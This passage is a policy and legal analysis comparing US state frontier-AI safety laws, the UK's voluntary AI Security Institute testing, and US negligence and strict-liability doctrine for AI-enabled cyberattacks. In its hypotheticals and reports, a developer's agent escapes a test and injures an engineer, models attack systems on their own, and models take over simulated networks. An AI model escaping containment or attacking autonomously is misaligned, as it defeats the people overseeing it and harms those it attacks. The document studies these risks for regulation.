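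Industry pressure probably mattered as well. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even the milder bill, and three other business groups, including CCIA, opposed it unless amended, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). An earlier draft of SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, but the enacted law has none. The 2030 date would have given the young auditing industry time to grow, according to another California Assembly analysis.

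New York's bill changed in a similar way. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have banned developers from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* lists original maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version replaced the ban with duties modelled on California's and cut the penalties by 90%. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

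The California and New York laws retain the idea of a duty of care in their findings, which declare that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". Findings are unenforceable, but all three laws leave other legal duties in place, so a victim can still sue for negligence and ask a court to decide what reasonable care required.

### The three laws compared

The table draws on California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

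| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Threshold of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | As in California | As in California |
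| Framework | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one, described "in detail" | Publish and follow one from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
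| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit on 1 January 2028 |

The deadlines also differ in when they start. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, so it can't delay the report until an investigation makes it certain. New York's choice of recipient is unusual because the Department of Financial Services also supervises banks, so it will receive evidence about dangerous models while overseeing some of the organisations that attackers might use them against. The department's AI office may share incident reports with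 other agencies and can add reporting requirements without a new law.

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine the same company up to €15 million. Developers below the threshold must also report critical incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

### An $800 million attack

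Suppose that in June 2027 a criminal group uses a model covered by these laws to break into a power company. The group directs the model throughout. The attack destroys equipment and other property worth $800 million, but nobody is hurt.

The model's developer would not have to report the attack to any of the three states, because the damage is $200 million below the threshold. The power company's total losses might well exceed $1 billion, but the laws count only damage to or loss of property. Lost electricity sales might not qualify, and a fall in the company's share price would not.

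| What happened | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Criminals direct the model; $800 million of damage | No: the damage is too small, and people were in charge |
| The model attacks on its own after one instruction; $800 million of damage | No: the damage is too small |
| Criminals direct the model; $1.2 billion of damage | Probably not, because people were in charge |
| The model attacks on its own after one instruction; $1.2 billion of damage | Yes: within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
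| The developer's own agent escapes from a test, attacks the company and injures one engineer | Yes, whatever the cost, because loss of control caused an injury |

The developer would have duties even without a report to file. The definition of catastrophic risk covers what could happen, and after an $800 million attack, a careful developer would have to treat a $1.2 billion attack as foreseeable. If the model could carry out such an attack without supervision, the developer's framework would have to address that risk.

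The states could also check whether the developer had kept its commitments. Suppose it had committed in its framework to block unsupervised attacks on power grids, then switched off the filter to save money. California or New York could seek a penalty for the breach, even though the damage was below $1 billion. The penalty for a first violation would be at most $1 million, or about an eighth of one per cent of the damage. Illinois could not do the same in June 2027 because its framework duty begins in January 2028.

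The power company would receive none of the penalties and would need to use other law to recover its losses. New York's Act also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, such as a power company that had ignored a known flaw. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the $800 million attack would have passed the threshold for critical harm, and the Attorney General could have asked whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

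### What the Illinois audit adds

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York have no equivalent to the law's audit requirement, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Developers there must describe how they use outside assessors, but they write the description themselves.

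From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on frameworks, risk assessments and public statements. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier AI safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but it can't make the fee depend on the result. It must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

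The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, the reasons for them, and how well the developer's internal controls work. It must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Unlike a published framework, the report can show whether the company kept its promises. For example, an auditor with access to the release records could check the House members' accusation about the model OpenAI released in February 2026. Auditors could make such checks without an accident or a letter from Congress to prompt them.

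But the auditor checks compliance rather than safety. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the company's danger thresholds are sensible. It also sets no minimum duration for an audit, and a short review of documents might miss the selective reporting that, according to Brundage and colleagues, takes auditors months to detect. Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, so they too may have to trust the auditor about the most sensitive parts.

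### Complying with a weak framework

The most serious objection to all three laws is that a company can write a weak framework and follow it. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject but sets no minimum standard. The company chooses the level at which a model counts as dangerous and the precautions it will take. Because the state can penalise it for breaking its own commitments, it has a reason to keep them vague. If it regrets a commitment, it can change the framework, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change.

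Supporters reply that disclosure produces the evidence needed for stricter rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as building the "information infrastructure" for future policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, presents SB 53 as a way for governments to avoid the risks of both acting too early, which may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting, which may leave people exposed. The American Enterprise Institute also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

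This reply is fairly convincing about frameworks. Once the large developers have all published theirs, a regulator can see which company tests least or sets the most lenient thresholds, and a victim's lawyer can point to precautions that competitors found practical. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how far a company can exaggerate how careful it is. In California and Illinois, whistleblower protection gives safety staff a way to report a company that ignores its framework.

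The reply is less convincing for incident reporting. The laws keep incident reports confidential and provide the public only with anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The reporting thresholds are also so high that many informative events need not be reported. Much of what is known about the Hugging Face breach comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers, although California's law had already been in force for more than six months.

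### California's next step

*Trust but Verify* appeared on 10 November 2026, when California still had to settle basic points about SB 53, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The paper calls the law a critical first step but argues for better outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government. Ziosi and the other writers have useful experience from several sides of the subject, which also gives some of them a stake in it. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

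By then California was already planning to go further. In September Newsom had ordered agencies to develop new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, propose that the state set baseline safety standards and that developers undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy models (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). They would also widen incident reporting and let the state shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

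These proposals would address the objection about weak frameworks, since a company could no longer choose all of its own standards. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027 (Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026)). Lawmakers introduced bills on self-improving AI and on independent oversight of frontier developers on the first day of the new legislative session in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). No such bill has passed yet, so SB 53 remains unchanged.

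### The argument over federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt these state laws by replacing or blocking them with federal law, and President Trump has pressed for this. In December 2025 he signed an order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reports. Six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

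Supporters of pre-emption reasonably argue that because developers release the same model nationwide, a few states can in effect set national policy, and companies could end up following dozens of conflicting rules. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the US population but 40% of the country's AI market, Capitol News Illinois reports. State officials also know less about foreign hackers than federal intelligence agencies do.

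So far, though, the frontier laws hardly conflict. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized", and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's too. Hayden, in *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, likewise rejects the Trump administration's claim that state AI laws in general form a dire "patchwork". That claim would be stronger if California adopted testing standards that no other state shared.

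The main federal proposal is a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. It closely follows the three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but would block state laws on developing AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks its pre-emption of state laws is so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. The timing supports that concern, because a three-year block could stop California from acting on what it has learned from SB 53.

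According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three laws let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards. In California and New York, this applies to incident reporting. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole Act, but only if the federal rules also required independent audits.

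## The United Kingdom's voluntary testing and the case for a legal duty

British government staff test many of the most capable AI models before release, which no official in California, New York or Illinois does. Yet Britain has no law on frontier AI, so developers don't have to publish a safety framework, report an escape by one of their agents or let anyone test their models. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended several new laws, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

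### From taskforce to security institute

The government set up a taskforce on advanced AI models in spring 2023 with £100 million. That November, during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The government defined safety broadly at the time, to cover preventing and reducing harm from AI "whether accidental or deliberate" (quoted in Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing). The institute was to study dangerous abilities such as hacking, effects on society such as bias, the security of AI systems, and loss of human control.

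In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work with the Home Office to set up a team on criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which was roughly true of its research on hacking and on loss of control.

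Critics such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that ministers had deliberately excluded bias. A year before the renaming, a House of Lords committee had complained that the government took a "narrow view of AI safety", according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee wanted more attention to near-term security and to risks to society. The new remit gave more attention to security but less to risks to society.

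The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes real examples of the excluded harms, including systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Many regulators handle some part of these harms, but no single body coordinates them. The renaming can account for only a little of that gap, because the institute tested models and never policed how prisons or employers used them.

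Kyle could change the remit by announcement because the institute has no statute of its own. The institute calls itself a research organisation within a government department on its page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a warning from its two directors. A later minister could narrow the remit again, or close the institute, without Parliament's approval.

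### What the institute can do with a bad result

Leading developers agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not binding. By May 2024 a House of Commons committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and publish its reasons, Wired-Gov reports. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* says the committee worried that an institute without the power to compel access might struggle to get it in future.

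Access has improved since. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in 2026 AISI had early access to several of the models that alarmed banks and governments. Developers give it some versions without safeguards and others with them, so that testers can look for ways around the safeguards, as they did with Claude Fable 5. The developer decides which version to provide, how long before launch to provide it, and whether testers may see any internal records. If testers get a model only a few days before release, the company has little time to fix what they find.

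When a test result is bad, AISI can tell the developer, brief ministers, alert the NCSC and publish the result, but it cannot delay the release or order the developer to add a safeguard. It has said since its first months that it does not certify any system as safe, so a developer cannot present an AISI test as official approval.

Publicity is therefore the institute's main means of pressure, though a developer that dislikes a published result can withhold its next model. AISI has shown little sign so far of holding back. In December it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-secured simulated network, an unflattering result for the company. But outsiders can't see which tests AISI asked to run but couldn't.

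### Ten gaps in the British system

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in October 2026. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), describes a first hearing at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day, followed by AISI and senior officials.

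*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps, nine of which fit the three questions that follow an attack.

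| Question | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Was the harm foreseeable? | No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds |
| What did the developer do to prevent it? | No legal power to get access to models; weak controls on internal use, training and containment; no power to restrict or halt deployment; weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| What proves it? | No independent verification of safety claims; no safety evidence required before release; no mandatory incident reports; weak protection for whistleblowers |
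| Who pays for the damage? | Inadequate liability and redress |

The first gap makes the others harder to close. AISI can report that a model took over a small company's simulated network in six attempts out of ten, but nobody in government has decided whether that is too often, so each developer sets its own limit. The committee believes elected ministers, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

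The gap on internal use matters because a British power that applied only once a model was released would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Irreversible release mainly means publishing a model's weights, since a developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, gave a recent example of the problem with verification. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but under a voluntary system no British official is entitled to read the redacted parts and judge whether it did.

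### A duty to prevent harm

The committee suggests that Britain may need five measures together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic measures. A developer can comply with California's law by following its own framework, even a weak one, but under the duty it would have to justify the precautions themselves. The duty could also stop developers from shifting responsibility by contract. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot dangers.

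How a developer would prove compliance depends on how strictly Parliament words the duty. Taken literally, a duty to prevent all harm would be impossible to meet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. If a developer had to prove that such a system could do no harm, it could not lawfully release the system. Some people would welcome that, but Parliament should then openly debate the duty as a ban.

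British workplace law offers a more practical model. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts have interpreted this to require a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Once prosecutors have shown that there was a risk, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This favours employers that keep good records, because they can show why they rejected a precaution.

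In some industries, companies must show that their operations are safe before they begin. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case and have the regulator accept it before they could operate.

A similar duty could require AI developers, before release, to write down the harms they could foresee, test for them and let AISI or another independent body repeat the important tests. Developers would record which safeguards they chose, which they rejected and why. They would then report serious incidents and revise their safety argument if an incident undermined it. After an attack, a regulator would compare these records with what the company knew at the time. Under this standard, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was not reasonably practicable to extend its existing monitoring to the July test.

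Workplace inspectors can draw on decades of accidents and accepted engineering practice, but AI developers and their regulators have very little of either. Courts might take years to settle what is practicable, and the models would have changed by then. Ministers could shorten the wait by issuing an official code of practice and updating it often, as regulators do in workplace safety. They would still have to fill the committee's first gap by deciding how much risk is too much.

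### The law for essential services

British law is already much stricter with the organisations that attackers might target. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply to operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. These operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to their systems and limit the effect of any incident. They have 72 hours to report an incident that significantly disrupts the service. Each sector has its own regulator, which can demand information, inspect operators and fine them up to £17 million. Banks follow financial rules instead, which is why the joint statement on frontier AI in May came from the financial authorities.

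The regulations set no fixed deadline for repairing a flaw. Many regulators assess operators against an NCSC framework that describes results, such as controlling access to a system and being able to recover it. The standard for "appropriate" measures therefore rises as the threat grows. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. An energy company that planned its defences in 2024 and has not reviewed them since would struggle to call them proportionate now.

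The government is replacing parts of this system through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Bill would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and raise fines. In the version introduced in November 2025, the most serious breaches could cost a company £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Technology providers would also have to tell customers about significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

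*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports a Lords committee's finding that the Bill does not introduce the security standards the country needs. The committee also wants the rules to cover more organisations, and it wants regulators to have enough resources to enforce them. In late November there was an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The attack supported the case for wider coverage because the Bill did not cover government services. Ministers responded by promising an amendment that would commit them to review whether it should.

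Two other amendments concern suppliers, and so could affect AI developers. In August the government proposed letting ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier on national security grounds. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). An AI supplier could lose customers across the energy and health sectors without anyone finding that it had been careless, and without knowing what it would have to change.

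The October amendment deals with AI directly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation. Smith's (2026) opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers. In Smith's account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions if they refuse. A developer could come under British law as a "critical supplier" if a power company or data centre used its model.

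Smith opposes the clause and so has reason to stress its breadth. But if Smith's account is right, the government was already seeking some of the powers that the Commons committee found missing a month later. The committee may still have counted access as a gap because the clause would have little effect without further regulations and might not cover a developer whose model no essential service used.

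### What ministers have said

Ministers became more willing to intervene during 2026. In a January parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that existing rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety already apply to AI and that AISI complements them. In a Lords debate in June, Lord Holmes attacked this as a "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

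The Hugging Face breach made the position harder to defend. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked in a letter of 4 September what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Kanishka Narayan, by then minister for AI, told Byrne that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration", but gave no further detail (Narayan, 2026). In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

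Four days after that report, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. Narayan also promised better government defences and a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents.

Burnham went further on 30 November after receiving the AISI letter, which said, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The prime minister set out four principles: people stay in control of AI, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. These would underpin a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. Byrne welcomed the principles as close to the committee's own.

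The principles are voluntary for now. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he announced no law requiring them to accept it. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The extra money will improve the tests, but it does not give AISI a right to carry them out. By convention the government should respond to the committee's report within two months, by mid-January 2027, but it missed the two-month deadline for the human rights committee's report.

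### Would a duty work on foreign companies?

Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation will slow their arrival, which would hurt defenders too. In October, for example, someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

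These figures suggest that a legal duty would reduce Britain's access to models only modestly. Developers held back 7% of releases in Britain even though it had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial priorities must explain most of those cases. If stricter regulation explained the whole difference between Britain and the EU, European-style rules would affect about four more releases in every hundred. But those four could include the most useful models, and a prevention duty might be stricter than the EU's rules. Britain can also lose access without regulating anything, as it did in June, when a decision in Washington cut it off from Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

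The committee makes the opposite economic argument, that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure estimates AI's possible effect on productivity and doesn't show that a legal duty would create the necessary trust.

Whether Britain could enforce a legal duty depends on the company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British regulator could reach it easily. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, but both have offices and paying customers in Britain, and both continue to sell in the EU, where the Commission can fine them. Parliament could apply the duty to anyone who supplies a model in Britain, much as the Online Safety Act does for online platforms. But a foreign company can resist. The American message board 4chan sued Ofcom, which enforces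 that Act, in an American court in August 2025, and refused to pay the £20,000 fine that Ofcom imposed that October. OpenAI would have more reason to comply, because it has far more to lose in Britain than 4chan does.

The objection is much stronger for Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. Such a company may have no British office or revenue, and criminals can run its model on their own computers. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction and that these open models are difficult to control once released. Ministers could ban a hospital from using one, but the ban would not prevent a gang from using it to attack the hospital. The best open models are only months behind the closed ones at hacking, so a duty that worked only on closed models would mainly give operators those months to prepare for each new level of ability. The extra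 time would help only if operators used it to repair their systems.

A legal duty might also make the voluntary tests worse. Developers now give AISI unprotected versions of their models partly because it can't punish them. If a regulator could use every bad result as evidence of a breach, company lawyers would advise sharing as little as the law allowed. The committee itself wants to protect the cooperation that AISI relies on. In British aviation, accident investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and a separate authority enforces the rules. Parliament could similarly protect cooperation by keeping AISI as a research body, giving it a legal right of access, and having another regulator decide whether a developer had done enough.

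## Negligence and strict liability in US law

In the United States, a developer can already be liable for failing to prevent harm, but only after somebody has suffered it and sued. The duty to take reasonable care comes from negligence law, which judges in each state have built up case by case and which applies to AI companies as it does to landlords and railways. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes California's vetoed SB 1047 as a bill that would have either created such a duty or spelled out an existing one. Lawyers have to reason from older cases about locks, fertiliser and tugboats, because no court appears to have applied the duty to a cyberattack carried out with a frontier model.

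### What a victim has to prove

Suppose criminals use a commercial model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies for lack of treatment. If the family sues the developer for negligence, they have to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the developer owed some care to people like the patient, who may never have used its product.
- **Breach:** it took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken.
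- **Causation:** the patient would probably have lived if the developer had taken that care, and the connection is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible.
- **Damage:** the patient suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Foreseeability matters to the first three elements of negligence: duty, breach and causation. Judges consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, and it also affects which precautions were reasonable and whether the defendant's conduct was closely enough connected to the harm.

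A family that proves a developer was obviously careless can still lose on causation. If the criminals would have switched to another model, the missing safeguard made no difference and the family would probably lose. Anthropic pointed to the option of switching models in defending Fable 5. The family also has to find out which model the criminals used.

The requirement to prove damage is mainly a problem for businesses. Courts in many states won't compensate financial losses from negligence if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A shop that can't take card payments because of an attack on a bank would face the same obstacle. Negligence law therefore suits the public safety frame much better than the economic one.

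### When a criminal misuses the product

The developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts have traditionally treated a deliberate crime as a "superseding cause", which relieves someone whose earlier carelessness contributed to the harm of liability. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made care necessary. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door lock broken after several robberies can't escape liability by blaming the next robber, because the lock was there to keep robbers out.

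In two terrorism cases, US courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the attack was foreseeable. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a company that made ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that the bombers had used as an explosive. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998 because the company could not have foreseen the bombing, partly because few people could have made such a complicated bomb. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a federal judge in New York let victims sue the airlines and Boeing over passenger screening and cockpit doors. The judge considered it foreseeable that hijackers who got into a cockpit would crash the plane.

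A developer would want a court to compare it with the fertiliser company, since both sell products with many harmless uses. That comparison gets weaker as models improve, because a model can supply the skill that the bombers' imitators would have lacked. A filter against hacking has the same purpose as a cockpit door, so a company that installs one can hardly say it never expected anyone to try to get past it. The developer's argument is stronger where the model contributed little, as with the Mexican agencies that the attacker broke into by hand.

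Judges are now considering liability for third-party crime in cases about shootings. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 attack at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also raised a free-speech defence, which the widow was still contesting in October (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

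The claims over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 may be harder for OpenAI to answer. The province of British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that its leaders refused (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits by victims and families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the courts find that warning signs in a user's conversations create a duty to strangers, developers that monitor for hacking will have to consider what they owe hackers' targets.

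### The Learned Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how much care is enough in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year, including the cost to customers whose harmless work it blocks, and an attack would cause a loss of $1.5 billion. If the chance of the attack is 2% a year, the expected loss is $30 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so leaving it out is negligent. At 1%, the expected loss is $15 million, so leaving it out is not negligent. The expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard at about 1.3%.

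This assumes that the safeguard would certainly stop the attack. If it would stop only half of such attacks, the court should count only half of the expected loss.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Share of attacks the safeguard stops | Expected loss avoided | Is it negligent to omit a $20 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | $30 million | Yes |
| 1% | All | $15 million | No |
| 2% | Half | $15 million | No |
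| 4% | Half | $30 million | Yes |

Nobody can measure the chance of a rare attack this precisely. Even if no attack of this size has ever happened, a court relying on that record alone would need it to span about 225 years to be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 1.3%. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, but frontier models change within months. Tests such as AISI's measure whether a model can complete an attack, but not how many criminals will try or how often they will get past the safeguards. Two experts might in good faith estimate the yearly chance at 0.5% and 5%, which would put the expected loss at either $7.5 million or $75 million.

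In practice, judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done and leave out the arithmetic. But the uncertainty remains, and jurors who have just heard about a disaster are likely to overestimate how probable it looked beforehand.

The victim normally has to prove negligence but knows the least about the risk. The developer has the test results, the logs of blocked requests and the reports of jailbreaks, so it should supply most of the evidence on how often its safeguards fail. Government agencies are better placed to estimate how many attackers are active. During a lawsuit, the victim can demand the developer's records, but the developer can produce only what it made and kept. After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI to preserve all relevant material (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan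 write that helping the public and policymakers understand such risks is arguably the chief task of frontier AI regulation for now. Courts can do little to help with this because they examine one accident at a time, usually years later.

### The case for strict liability

A court could avoid the question of reasonable care by applying strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its activity causes however careful it was. US courts do this for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous", such as blasting with dynamite. Blasting can send debris somewhere unexpected even when the company takes every precaution.

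In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, argues that advanced AI should be subject to strict liability as an ultrahazardous activity. Models are getting better at hacking, and their safeguards will always be imperfect, so a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful. Under strict liability, judges and juries would no longer have to interpret the latest research to decide what was reasonable. Companies would have a stronger reason to improve their safeguards and could not leave the public to pay for failures. Porcaro suggests that a victim might be able to recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it.

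A strictly liable developer would still compare the $20 million safeguard with the expected loss, but it would use its own estimate of the probability of harm and would pay if that estimate was too low. This is a considerable advantage of strict liability, since the developer knows more about its model than a jury would.

Courts would have to extend the doctrine to reach that result. Porcaro acknowledges that they have traditionally applied it to risks of physical harm, meaning injury and property damage, rather than financial loss or stolen data. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, an activity must also be out of the ordinary to count as abnormally dangerous. Frontier models have many ordinary uses. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI itself lists banking,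 medical diagnosis, drug research and protection against cyberattacks among the uses of AI. A court is unlikely to find a product that people use for homework abnormally dangerous. It might be more receptive to a narrower claim about running hundreds of hacking agents without the usual safeguards, because very few companies do that.

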